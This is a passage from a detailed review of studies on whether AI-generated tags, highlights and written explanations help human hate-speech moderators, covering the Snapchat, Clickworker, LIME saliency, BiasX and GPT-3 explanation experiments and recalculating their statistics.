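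Overall accuracy is a poor check, however, because 90% of the posts were violations, and someone who pressed "violation" every time without reading would have scored 90%. With posts alone, the most accurate moderator scored 92.13% and the least accurate 73.13%. The least accurate moderator disagreed with the labels on 215 of 800 posts. Only 80 of the 800 were labeled as breaking no rule, so this moderator would have left up at least 135 posts labeled as violations.

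Some of the professional moderators' "errors" may be mistakes in the crowdworkers' labels, since professionals probably did not make that many clear mistakes. Labeling mistakes add noise in every setting and make a real effect of explanations harder to see.

The 80 posts that broke no rule are a better test of overreliance, because a moderator who trusted the tags on those posts would decide wrongly. Accuracy did not change significantly on them either. Each setting had 2,000 judgments of these posts (80 for each of 25 moderators). If the researchers pooled those judgments and accuracy was around 80%, a fall of more than about 2.5 percentage points would have been significant, and the true fall is unlikely to exceed about 5 points, or four extra wrong removals among the 80 posts. These limits are rough because the paper plots each moderator's scores without stating the averages. If the researchers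 compared the moderators' individual scores instead, a larger fall could have gone undetected.

Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the tags did not badly mislead experienced moderators under these conditions. If the moderators had simply followed the tags, their accuracy on these posts would have fallen sharply.

Accuracy was also stable on the 80 violations with wrong explanations, but this is weak evidence about overreliance because the altered tags still indicated the correct verdict.

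Explanations can make working reviewers more accurate in other settings. At Google, highlighting relevant passages with a language model raised human raters' precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points, according to *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024). The raters' queue covered more than 20 policies on harmful content, whereas the Snapchat moderators dealt only with hate speech, and nearly all the posts they saw were violations. Finding the relevant passage may be a bigger part of the work when there are more rules to check.

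### What the moderators said

In a short survey after the experiment, 21 of the 25 moderators (84%) preferred structured explanations, two preferred generic ones and two had no preference.

| How moderators used the explanations | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently | 2 (8%) | 15 (60%) |
| Only when in doubt | 20 (80%) | 8 (32%) |
| Ignored them | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |

Most moderators said they read the text of a rule only when a post puzzled them, which fits the finding that generic explanations saved no time. One of the three moderators who were slower with tags reported ignoring them, so the tags may not have caused that person's slowdown.

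The moderators' preference for the tags is only weak evidence that the tags helped them, though. At least 12 of the 21 who preferred the tags were not significantly faster with them. They may have liked the tags for another reason, such as the work feeling easier, or they may have saved too little time for the study to detect. They were also giving opinions on a tool that their own employer had helped to test.

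Some moderators criticised the accuracy of the tags, so they had noticed at least some of the planted errors. Others said they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the tagged words in context. They thought the tags should be a guide for someone who is reading the post anyway, and they did not think a different design would make them faster. Reading the post probably helps explain why the wrong tags did so little damage, but it also limits how much time tags can save.

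In their regular work, moderators are usually unsure about a post because it contains slang or unfamiliar words or symbols, or because they lack the cultural context. Tags help little with these problems. A moderator who does not recognise a slur learns from a tag that the word is derogatory, but not what it means or who uses it. The researchers suggest adding free-text explanations for difficult posts, which they think could improve accuracy but not speed.

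### What would happen with less reliable tags

In their 2025 paper on synthetic training posts, Calabrese and colleagues describe the gain in speed as "contingent on these [explanations] being reliable". That is plausible, but the Snapchat study did not test it. The share of wrong explanations was 20% throughout, and the study does not report separate times for posts with right and wrong explanations.

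The average saving of 1.34 seconds combines the 80% of posts with correct tags and the 20% with wrong ones, and very different effects on the two groups could produce the same average. We therefore can't tell from it what would happen with a model that makes more mistakes. The table below shows three possibilities, assuming that moderators would keep using the tags in the same way.

| Effect of a wrong explanation | Implied saving from a correct one | Average saving if 50% are wrong |
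|---|---|---|
| Saves as much time as a correct one | 1.34 s | 1.34 s |
| Makes no difference | 1.68 s | 0.84 s |
| Costs three extra seconds | 2.43 s | None: 0.29 s slower |

If wrong tags save as much time as correct ones, moderators would work just as fast however bad the model was, but they would probably be skimming, which could make them less accurate. If wrong tags slow moderators by three seconds because they stop to work them out, there would be no overall time saving once about 45% of explanations were wrong. The published results don't show which case applies.

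Moderators would probably also change their behaviour as errors became more common. They might stop looking at the tags, which would protect their accuracy but remove any benefit from showing them. The researchers made their planted errors subtle to avoid this reaction, but a real model would make obvious errors too. The researchers also note that models available in 2024 could not reach even 80% correct explanations.

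The number of wrong removals depends on the mix of posts as well as the error rate. Suppose wrong tags lower accuracy by 5 percentage points on posts that break no rule, roughly the largest fall consistent with the study's results. In the study, 100 of every 1,000 posts broke no rule, so this would mean five extra wrong removals per 1,000 posts. In the Bluesky sample of suspicious but unlabelled posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected, about 650 of every 1,000 broke no rule. If a faulty model put incriminating tags on all of those, the same fall in accuracy would mean about 33 extra wrong removals per 1,000.

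### Other posts, other platforms and longer use

The study covers only hate speech in English text, because no dataset with structured explanations existed for other languages or for images. Moderators on most platforms also deal with nudity, scams, threats and other harmful content, often in pictures and video. Explanations that tag words cannot be applied directly to video, where moderators spend their time watching the footage.

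PLEAD's posts differed from Snapchat's in their slang, abbreviations and topics, which could have raised or lowered the benefit of the tags. Tags might help more with unfamiliar posts, because the moderator has more to work out, or with familiar ones, as the order effect weakly suggests.

All 25 moderators worked for one platform and took part because they volunteered or were available. Each used the tags for about four hours. Over weeks of use, moderators might learn to read the tags faster, but they might also trust them more and check them less, particularly if they had a quota to meet. The researchers told the moderators that they were being timed, which may have encouraged them to hurry in every setting, but nothing in the paper suggests that they faced the daily targets or penalties of ordinary work.

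No replication with other professional moderators and no reanalysis of the Snapchat data appears to have been published by December 2026. The researchers released the moderators' anonymised judgments. If the files include the time of each decision and identify the altered explanations, anyone could check whether wrong tags slowed moderators down and whether their accuracy on harmless posts changed as they got used to the tags.

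## Highlighted words: correct tags, random tags and a classifier that is often wrong

The tags that Snapchat's moderators saw came from human annotators, with errors added on purpose. Two experiments with crowdworkers tested highlights from real models. Carvallo and colleagues, whose tagging system starts with GPT-4o, found that tags made people more accurate but slower. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, coloured the words that had most influenced a classifier. They used tweets on which the classifier was wrong half the time, and people did about as well as chance.

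### Seven versions of one task

Carvallo and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers through the crowdwork marketplace Clickworker. The paper's ethics statement calls them professional moderators, but given how they were recruited, it is safer to treat them as crowdworkers. Each person read about 63 posts and judged whether each one was hate speech.

The experiment had seven settings. In one, people saw only the post. In three others, they also saw one of the following: intent tags (highlights on words that express a threat or derogation, for example), group tags (highlights on mentions of social groups), or the classifier's estimate of the probability that the post was hateful. The last three were random versions of these, with highlights on random words or a random number in place of the probability.

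| Shown with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Rating of the highlights (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 | – |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, while group tags made almost no difference. If the roughly 6,300 judgments were split equally among the settings, the true gain from intent tags is probably between 8 and 16 points. That range should be somewhat wider because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

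According to the abstract, people with intent tags outperformed the classifier by 12.9%. That figure is relative (79 divided by 70), and the lead is nine percentage points. Without tags, people were three points behind the classifier. The classifier also used the intent tags, so people seem to have added something beyond the information in the tags.

Accuracy did not change at Snapchat. The difference is most likely due to how much the tags revealed about whether a post was harmful. Every intent in Carvallo and colleagues' scheme is a form of hostility, so a harmless post should have no intent tag, and people could take any intent tag to mean the post was harmful. Group tags reveal much less, since people mention social groups in all kinds of posts. At Snapchat, the tags made every post look like a violation, so they didn't help people tell violations from harmless posts.

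The tags in the experiment may have been better than the model's usual output because of how the posts were chosen. Five senior moderators picked posts from a collection that the model had already tagged, and the researchers kept those on which at least four of the five agreed. The moderators may have skipped posts with strange tags.

The paper does not give the share of tags that were right, or people's accuracy when the tags were wrong, so people could have relied far too heavily on the tags without the average showing it. Suppose the tags pointed to the right verdict on 80% of posts, and people judged 90% of those correctly. With 79% accuracy overall, they would have judged only 35% of the remaining posts correctly, about half their accuracy without tags.

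### What the random tags rule out

Accuracy with random intent tags was 66%, about the same as with no tags. The gain from the real tags must therefore have come from what they marked, rather than from a general effect of highlighting, such as colour making people read more carefully.

People also noticed the difference, rating the real intent tags 3.81 out of 5 for helpfulness and the random ones 2.69. The paper's claim that intent tags increased perceived helpfulness by 41% comes from these ratings. It compares real tags with random ones because people who saw no highlights had nothing to rate.

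However, random tags are a poor substitute for a model's real mistakes. People can ignore a derogation tag on a word like "yesterday" because it is obviously meaningless. Models tend to make more plausible errors, like the ones planted in the Snapchat study. The 66% figure suggests that people can disregard meaningless tags, but a platform can learn little from it about whether they would catch a convincing mistake.

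People were much worse at telling real probabilities from random ones. On average, they rated the real numbers 3.08 and the random ones 3.12, even though the researchers had calibrated the real numbers. A person can compare a tag with the words it marks but cannot check a bare number. The paper describes this rating as how certain the model seemed, which is not quite the same as how useful the number was, so the comparison is imperfect.

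The random probabilities did not visibly reduce accuracy, which stayed at 67%. They would have favored the wrong verdict about half the time, so anyone who followed them would have scored about 50%. Most people apparently gave them little weight. The real probabilities may have raised accuracy slightly, but with about 900 judgments per setting, a gain of four points could be due to chance.

### Where the extra seconds went

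People took 6.3 seconds (23%) longer per post with intent tags than with no tags. At Snapchat, tags saved 1.34 seconds. Crowdworkers who were new to the tags may have needed longer to understand them than moderators who already knew the categories.

Some of the increase may not come from reading tags. People who saw highlights also rated them with stars on the same screen, and the results list no such rating for posts shown alone. If the timer covered the whole screen, the 6.3 seconds included time spent on the rating.

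The random tags help here as well, because people rated those too. Compared with random tags of the same type, people took 5 seconds less with real intent tags and 5.4 seconds less with real group tags. (The paper's text gives 30 seconds for group tags, but its table gives 34.12.) Presumably they spent time looking for meaning in the random tags. It is still uncertain whether real tags slow people down compared with no tags. Repeating the experiment without the star rating would settle this.

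Taking the times at face value, the value of the tags depends on whether a platform cares more about speed or mistakes:

| | Posts judged per hour | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 133 | 89 | 44 |
| Intent tags | 108 | 85 | 23 |
| Random intent tags | 94 | 62 | 32 |

With intent tags, people made nearly as many correct decisions per hour as they did without tags, and about half as many wrong ones. A platform would need about a quarter more working hours to clear a fixed queue with these tags. Random tags were worse than no tags, because people got through far fewer posts and were no more accurate.

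### How LIME decides which words to colour

Nguyen and colleagues used a different kind of highlight, a saliency map, which colours words according to how much they affected the classifier's decision but does not label them.

The researchers made their maps with LIME, a method from 2016 that works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's answers. LIME makes many copies of a post with different words deleted, and asks the classifier to score each copy. Here are four versions of "immigrants are parasites" with invented scores:

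| Version | Classifier's score for hate |
|---|---|
| "immigrants are parasites" | 0.90 |
| "immigrants are" | 0.60 |
| "are parasites" | 0.40 |
| "are" | 0.10 |

LIME then looks for a simple sum that comes close to reproducing the scores:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + ... + bₙzₙ

Each *z* is 1 if the copy keeps a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. Each *b* is the amount that word adds to the score, and *b₀* is the score with all the words removed. Copies that keep most of the post get more weight, because the aim is to describe how the classifier behaves on this post and very similar ones.

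In the example, the sum fits exactly if "immigrants" adds 0.50, "parasites" adds 0.30, "are" adds nothing and *b₀* is 0.10. The map would colour "immigrants" more strongly than "parasites". The strongest colour marks the word that most affected this classifier's output, though a moderator might take it to mark the most hateful word. Here it reveals a flaw, since the classifier gives more weight to the mention of immigrants than to the insult.

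The sum can also mislead because it assumes that each word contributes separately. Suppose another classifier gives 0.90 when both "immigrants" and "parasites" are present and 0.10 otherwise. If the four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each word 0.40. The map would colour both words equally, as if each were suspicious by itself, although only the combination raises the score. Hate speech often depends on combinations, which is why the policy behind PLEAD allows "artists are parasites".

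People may misread the colours even when the calculation behind them is accurate, because LIME scores each word separately while readers are influenced by the words around it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) describes a user study in which the marking of neighbouring words changed how important people thought a word was. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether the words formed a phrase.

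### Twelve flagged tweets, six of them harmless

For the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to find anti-Asian hate in tweets about COVID-19. On test data, 77% of its flags were correct, and it found 71% of the hateful tweets. They took the 13 flagged tweets the classifier was least confident about and dropped one because they could not make a suitable counterfactual for it. Two students had labelled the remaining 12 and agreed that six were hateful and six were not.

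These 12 tweets resemble the uncertain cases that platforms leave to people. But with so few tweets, one or two odd ones could affect the results considerably.

The final analysis included 283 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. All lived in the United States, and about half identified as Asian. Everyone knew that an AI had flagged each tweet as anti-Asian hate. Of these people, 93 saw the tweets alone, 97 saw them with saliency maps, and 93 saw them with counterfactual rewrites, such as one that replaced "chinese virus" with "corona virus".

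The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because the software they tried produced poor ones. One program, Polyjuice, changed a tweet about the "Chinese virus" to refer to a "christmas virus". ChatGPT's versions differed too much from the original tweets. The experiment therefore tested better counterfactuals than a platform could have generated at the time, although the verdicts they explained were often wrong.

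### Accuracy no better than agreeing every time

Average accuracy was 47.6% with saliency maps and 46.5% with counterfactuals, according to the preprint. Someone who accepted all 12 flags without reading the tweets would have scored 50%.

The scoring may have understated people's accuracy. They could label a tweet as anti-Asian hate, hateful in some other way, or not hateful, and the researchers counted the first two answers as "hate". But the reference labels covered only anti-Asian hate, so a person who correctly recognized another kind of hate could be marked wrong.

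There is also an error in the reported comparison between the two formats. The preprint gives a significant difference in favour of saliency maps, with t = 2.31 and p = .022. The *t* statistic is the gap between two averages divided by the standard error of that gap. It can be recalculated from the printed averages, the standard deviations (0.1036 and 0.1088) and the group sizes:

t = (0.4759 − 0.4651) / √(0.1036²/97 + 0.1088²/93) = 0.0108 / 0.0154 ≈ 0.7

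A value of 0.7 is far from significant. The same calculation gives roughly the reported values for the study's other main comparisons, so the problem seems confined to accuracy. Either the test or at least one of the averages is wrong. The reported effect size (Cohen's *d* of 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation) would require a gap of about 3.6 percentage points, but the printed averages differ by 1.1.

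Even the larger gap is less than half a tweet per person. It would put the groups at about 50% and 47%, or 48% and 44%, depending on which average is wrong. In every case, neither group did better than someone who accepted every flag. The claim that saliency maps led to better decisions than counterfactuals needs a new calculation from the study's released data. The researchers report that neither format significantly improved accuracy over seeing the tweet alone.

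This is to be expected if explanations help people mainly by hinting at the verdict. Every tweet was flagged, and a saliency map highlights the words behind a flag whether or not the flag is correct. A careful reader could still notice when the highlighted words were harmless, but there is no sign that many did. The preprint does not report results separately for the six correctly flagged tweets and the six wrongly flagged ones, so it is unclear whether either format led people to accept more false flags.

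A smaller experiment shows that researchers can mistake overreliance for success. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues (2023) built a dashboard that coloured influential words, showed the model's confidence and listed similar posts. They tested it on 40 volunteers, mostly university students, who were not trained moderators. Dashboard users working in German agreed with the suggested label 76% of the time, more often than people who saw the model's label alone or a label from a human. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that explanations improve decisions.

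But the German model was right only 68% of the time about whether a text was hateful. If that rate held for the texts in the experiment, people must have accepted a wrong label on at least 8% of them. Each group had only ten people per language. In English, people agreed most with AI labels that a human had revised. The study gives some reason to think people find explanations persuasive, but it doesn't show that they judged more accurately.

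### Time and discomfort

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people took longer with both formats than when they read the tweet alone. Nguyen and colleagues considered this too obvious to discuss and showed it only in a chart. It is not that obvious, since tags made Snapchat's moderators faster, but it is consistent with the slower times in the Clickworker study. A counterfactual roughly doubles the text a person has to read.

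The experiment also measured how people felt, which few studies of explanations do. Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, on a five-point scale. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points out of a possible 24 for people who saw only the tweets, and by 1.7 points for those who also saw saliency maps. The difference is statistically significant (p = .033) but imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 3.3 points.

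Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps let people look at a few coloured words instead of reading the whole sentence. If so, the maps make the task easier, but someone who hasn't read the sentence can't tell whether the classifier classified it correctly. Moderators who read the whole post anyway, as some at Snapchat did, might benefit little.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The researchers compared three conditions on five measures, then compared Asian with non-Asian participants on the same measures in each condition, for a total of about 30 tests. If nothing had any effect, one or two tests would be significant by chance. At least six were, counting the doubtful result on accuracy, so some of the effects are probably real. But the lowest p-value is .012, and any one of the significant results could be due to chance.

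Changing the post itself is a more direct way to protect moderators. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rewrites the offensive words in milder language. In the full version, moderators could click to see the original. Eighty people moderated comments for a fictional news site, some with all or part of the tool and some without it.

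People who saw the altered comments rated them as less severe, but reported no less negative emotion or fatigue than the control group. Even so, they were much more positive about the tool in interviews, describing it as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the original words. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. The study had 80 people in four groups, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Nguyen and colleagues found for saliency maps, and the two results don't contradict each other.

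### When the moderator belongs to the target group

An explanation can affect moderators differently depending on whether the hatred is aimed at people like them. With counterfactuals, negative feelings rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 among the others (p = .045). Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups with saliency maps or with the tweet alone. This is only limited evidence against counterfactuals, because a gap that is significant in one condition and not in another may still be of similar size in both. A direct test would compare the size of the gap across conditions.

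Asian participants were also faster than the others with counterfactuals, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets (about 21 seconds each) compared with 349 seconds (about 29 each). The researchers suggest that many Asian participants had encountered such abuse before and recognised it sooner.

Counterfactuals may also have influenced people's opinions. Before and after the task, participants rated their agreement with three statements, one about eating habits in China and South Korea and two about China's government. The increase in agreement, which the researchers call "stereotype activation", averaged 0.19 points on a five-point scale with counterfactuals and 0.10 with the tweet alone (p = .023).

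One of the counterfactuals suggests how this could happen. The original tweet called the Chinese cowards and losers and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". Deleting only the hashtag changed the classifier's label, so participants saw the insult itself presented as not hateful. A moderator who sees many counterfactuals like this one could mistake the classifier's consistent errors for the policy.

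However, the measure is crude. It counts increases in agreement and ignores decreases, so people who answer a little differently the second time for no particular reason raise the average. Two of the three statements concern the Chinese government, and a person could agree with them without being prejudiced against Asian people. The effect is less than a tenth of a point.

If the differences in speed and discomfort are real, they create a bad incentive. A platform that used counterfactuals could save about a quarter of the review time by sending anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would bear more of the distress. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the platform might instead assign posts targeting a minority to moderators from other groups. That would spare the people most affected, but if the researchers' explanation of the time difference is right, it would also take the posts away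 from the moderators who recognise the abuse most quickly.

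## Written explanations of implied prejudice

Tags and highlights can only mark words that are in the post, so they help little when the prejudice is implied. "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!" contains no insult, but it suggests that the woman it addresses could not have written the code herself. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people catch more posts like this when a sentence next to the post states the implication. Explanations that the researchers wrote made crowdworkers more accurate. Explanations from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, helped much less and sometimes misled people.

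### Putting the implication into words

The explanations follow the Social Bias Frames format, which Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) introduced. Annotators judge whether a post is offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, whether the post is lewd, and whether it targets a group or only an individual. If it targets a group, they name the group, write down what the post implies about it, and say whether the writer seems to belong to it. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the group is women and the implied statement is that women are less qualified.

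Three crowdworkers annotated each of the 44,671 posts in this way. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a post was offensive only 76% of the time. The language models of the time predicted offensiveness fairly well, with an F1 of about 79%, but were poor at writing the implied statement.

BiasX shows a moderator only the target group and the implied stereotype. The original format has no explanation for harmless posts, so Zhang and colleagues added one. For a post that swears about the weather, the explanation might be "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

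### Four groups, thirty posts

The researchers recruited 454 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace. Everyone had completed four practice rounds and labelled two easy posts correctly. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, and everyone judged the same 30 posts.

| Condition | Shown if the explainer thought the post toxic | Shown if the explainer thought it harmless | Median time per post |
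|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Nothing | 10.6 s |
| Target group only | The group, as named by GPT-3.5 | "N/A" | 14.6 s |
| Model explanation | The group and the implied stereotype, from GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's reason why the post is harmless | 15.0 s |
| Expert explanation | The same, from the researchers | The researchers' reason | 14.9 s |

GPT-3.5 first classified each post as offensive or not, then wrote an explanation to match. People did not see the classification, but they could easily work it out, because a stereotype meant "toxic" and "N/A" meant "harmless". All three kinds of help therefore hinted at the answer. The study had no condition that showed the classification alone, so its results cannot separate how much the reasons helped from how much the hint did.

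People chose one of four labels for each post. "Allow" was for inoffensive posts, and "Lenient" was for anger or swearing without prejudice. "Moderate" was for posts with stereotypes or prejudice, which received a warning, and "Block" was for hate speech and encouragement of violence, which were removed.

Ten of the posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten looked toxic but were harmless. To find the 20 hard posts, the researchers trained a classifier on the Social Bias Frames collection and reviewed the posts it got wrong. They discarded mislabeled posts and kept those that at least two researchers considered hard but unambiguous.

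### Two measures of accuracy

Compared with no explanation, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts, 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones and 4.7 points overall. These two sets and the set of easy posts were the same size, so accuracy on the easy posts must have fallen by just under a point. Model explanations raised accuracy on the hard toxic posts by 2.4 points.

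With about 113 people in each condition, a difference on ten posts has a margin of error of at least about four points either way. The gain from expert explanations is probably real, but the gain from GPT-3.5's explanations could easily be due to chance.

The paper also gives a second set of figures, which show how often the explanations and the people were right:

| Posts | Model explanations that were right | People with model explanations | People with expert explanations |
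|---|---|---|---|
| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All 30 | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

The two sets of figures can't be on the same scale, so they shouldn't be combined. On the hard toxic posts, expert explanations are 4.8 points ahead of model ones when calculated from the gains (7.2 minus 2.4), but 7.7 points ahead in the table.

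The table uses a yes-or-no measure, which counts "Allow" and "Lenient" as harmless and "Moderate" and "Block" as toxic. The gains most likely come from a stricter measure that requires the exact label. Choosing "Moderate" for a post whose correct label is "Block" counts as correct only on the yes-or-no measure.

The difference matters because the paper gives no yes-or-no accuracy for people without explanations. If expert explanations also added 7.2 points on that measure, unaided people would have scored 56.9%, slightly above the 56.4% scored by people with GPT-3.5's help. If GPT-3.5 had added 2.4 points, unaided people would have scored 54.0%. The published averages therefore don't show whether GPT-3.5 helped people tell toxic posts from harmless ones.

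People often disregarded good advice. The expert explanations were always right and pointed to the answer, yet people still judged 36% of the hard toxic posts harmless.

### When the explanation is wrong

GPT-3.5's explanations presented four of the ten hard toxic posts as harmless. The researchers judged only the verdict each explanation implied and did not separately score the reasons it gave. With only ten posts, the model's long-run accuracy on similar posts could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

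The paper reports people's judgments for only one of the four. Without an explanation, 55.4% judged the post correctly, compared with 39.8% of those shown GPT-3.5's explanation that it was harmless. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the explanation misled at least 28% of those who would have judged the post correctly without it. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, and Zhang and colleagues chose this post to illustrate the problem, so the typical effect may be smaller.

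Judging by the averages, the other wrong explanations may have done similar damage. If people did as well with GPT-3.5's six correct explanations as with the experts' (64.1%), they must have judged only about 45% of the other four posts correctly to bring the average down to 56.4%. Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway, because the posts GPT-3.5 got wrong may also have been harder for people.

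A correct explanation from the same model could have just as large an effect. Without help, 39.7% of people flagged a post that said a transgender woman was "still a man". The figure was 60.2% with GPT-3.5's explanation and 58.1% with the experts'.

People seem to have had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. In a survey afterwards, 77.1% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw the experts' explanations. A platform that judged such a tool by moderators' opinions might not notice that the tool was wrong about four in ten of the posts it was meant to help with.

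### What thirty hand-picked posts can show

Zhang and colleagues used a small fixed set of posts so that many people would judge each one, and because explanations and reliable labels take effort to produce. With so few posts, each one has a large effect on the average, and adding participants would not change that. A 20-point change on one post, like the one about the transgender woman, moves a ten-post average by two points, which is nearly the whole gain from model explanations.

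Some of the reference answers are also debatable. The instructions list "offensive or dark jokes" as examples for the "Moderate" label, but the researchers counted "What's Jesus's favorite gun? A nail gun" as harmless. They counted a joke about incest in Alabama as toxic, although the written rule concerns minority groups. Participants with more liberal politics scored higher on all three sets of posts. These participants may have followed the instructions more closely, or their views may have been closer to the researchers' answers.

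The rules were only a few sentences long, and Röttger and colleagues found that rules this short may not be enough to make people agree. Professional moderators might already know that a remark about a boyfriend's coding counts as a stereotype, so they might gain less from an explanation.

The mix of posts was also unusual, with half of them toxic and two thirds hard. Explanations made almost no difference on easy posts, so the overall gain of 4.7 points would shrink in a queue with more of them.

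### The case for slower review

The paper's subtitle refers to "thinking slow", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition. Zhang and colleagues argue that moderators under pressure rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a post without slurs is harmless. An explanation should make them stop and consider what the post implies. Mistakes can silence minorities or leave them exposed to abuse, so the researchers think the extra time is justified "to a degree".

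In the study, expert explanations added 4.3 seconds per post and 47 correct decisions per 1,000 posts, which works out to roughly a minute and a half of extra work for each additional correct decision. For GPT-3.5's explanations on hard toxic posts, it would be about three minutes, assuming that the gain in correct decisions is real and that these posts took no longer than the others.

Whether explanations are worth the extra 4.3 seconds per post depends on how else that time could be used. An unaided review took 10.6 seconds, so the same time would let a second person check about 40% of the posts. The study did not compare explanations with a second opinion. The extra time is also not inevitable, since Calabrese and colleagues found that tags made professional moderators at Snapchat faster.

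There is not enough evidence that people who took longer were judging posts more carefully. Those who saw only the name of the targeted group spent four extra seconds on a post, far more than it takes to read one or two words. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to additional thinking, and 56% of these participants called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. But the researchers found no improvement in accuracy. Participants may have spent the time trying to work out why the screen named a group at all.

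Park and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they softened the offensive words in comments. People took an average of 26.1 minutes to judge 100 comments instead of 18.1. The share of hateful comments they caught rose from 62% to 67%, which was not statistically significant. The study was small enough to have missed a gain as large as the one in BiasX, so it doesn't support slower review but is only weak evidence against it.

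Zhang and colleagues cite *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) for the claim that shortcuts harm people's performance. The study looked at 73 crowdworkers who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Those who showed signs of low effort, such as working fast or copying from the passage, wrote questions that a model could more easily answer by using shortcuts. This shows that crowdworkers cut corners and that their work suffers, but it does not show that people judge posts better when something slows them down.

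### Explanations only on hard posts

To save time, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on hard posts. Their results support this in principle, because explanations did not improve accuracy on easy posts. If one post in ten were hard, explanations would add an average of less than half a second per post, instead of 4.3 seconds.

A platform can't easily tell which new posts are hard. The researchers could because they had the right answers and could see where their classifier had failed. A platform without those answers could use the classifier's confidence instead, but a classifier can be wrong with high confidence, particularly about a post with no suspicious words. The classifier had passed the study's hard toxic posts as harmless. On a platform using that classifier, such posts would reach a moderator only if something else, such as a user's report, drew attention to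 them.

If explanations appear only on difficult posts, moderators may learn to assume that a post without one is easy. They would then give less scrutiny than before to a subtle insult that the software failed to flag as difficult.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the proposal in content moderation. *Selective Explanations* (2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite for it, describes a method for choosing which parts of a model's reasoning to show, based on what the reader is likely to find relevant, rather than for choosing between easy and hard cases. The Reddit system that Goyal and colleagues designed is closer to the proposal because moderators can ask for more detail when they need it, but it hasn't been tested on moderators either.

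Outside moderation, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that users made better decisions when explanations appeared only while their trust in the AI was low. In one task, constant explanations made distrustful users more likely to reject correct advice. This supports showing explanations selectively, although the study decided when to show them based on the user's trust, not the difficulty of the case.

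The closest test of AI help on hard cases comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check sentences written by an AI, then looked at the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about 60.5% of these, close to GPT-3.5's score on the hard toxic posts, while unaided workers were right about 69.3%. Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve their accuracy, because it made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

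Workers did better, at 73.3%, when they saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, this evidence no longer helped, and they were less accurate with the version that included the AI's verdict and confidence than when they worked alone.

If moderation works the same way, a model's explanations of hard posts could do experienced moderators more harm than good. It might be safer to show them material they can judge for themselves, such as the conversation around a post or the meaning of unfamiliar slang, which often puzzled the moderators at Snapchat.

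## One-sided GPT-3 explanations that change people's judgments

In the BiasX experiment, GPT-3.5 chose its own verdicts and was wrong about five of the 30 posts, too few to measure how much harm a wrong explanation does. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang and colleagues (2023) got far more wrong explanations by telling an older model, GPT-3, which verdict to defend. GPT-3's explanations moved crowdworkers' ratings of tweets by up to half a point on a five-point scale. The study also found that people "misclassified" about 20% of the tweets after reading explanations, but ordinary disagreement between people could produce a similar figure.

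### One tweet, eight versions

The researchers took 100 posts from HateXplain, a public dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab in which three annotators labelled each post. They chose 25 posts that no annotator had called hateful, 25 that one had, 25 that two had and 25 that all three had. The annotators had therefore split two to one on half of the sample.

In the first round, crowdworkers saw only the tweet and rated how hateful it was from 1 to 5. In the second, they also saw one argument from GPT-3, either that the tweet was hateful or that it was not. In the third, they saw both arguments side by side, or a short note on the tweet's background.

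GPT-3 wrote the arguments using two kinds of prompt. With the direct prompt, it had to explain why the tweet was hateful, or why it wasn't. With the step-by-step prompt, it had to work through the tweet in stages before reaching the verdict it had been given. For example, it might argue that "Women like me are scum? Shut up" is hateful because it contains an insult, or not hateful because the writer rejects that insult. GPT-3 argued both sides of every tweet, so half of its one-sided arguments contradicted the dataset's label.

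Each tweet had eight versions: the tweet alone, one with the background note, and three formats for each of the two prompts. Three people rated each version, for a total of 2,400 people judging one tweet each. The researchers kept only responses from people who had answered some simple arithmetic questions correctly.

### How far the ratings moved

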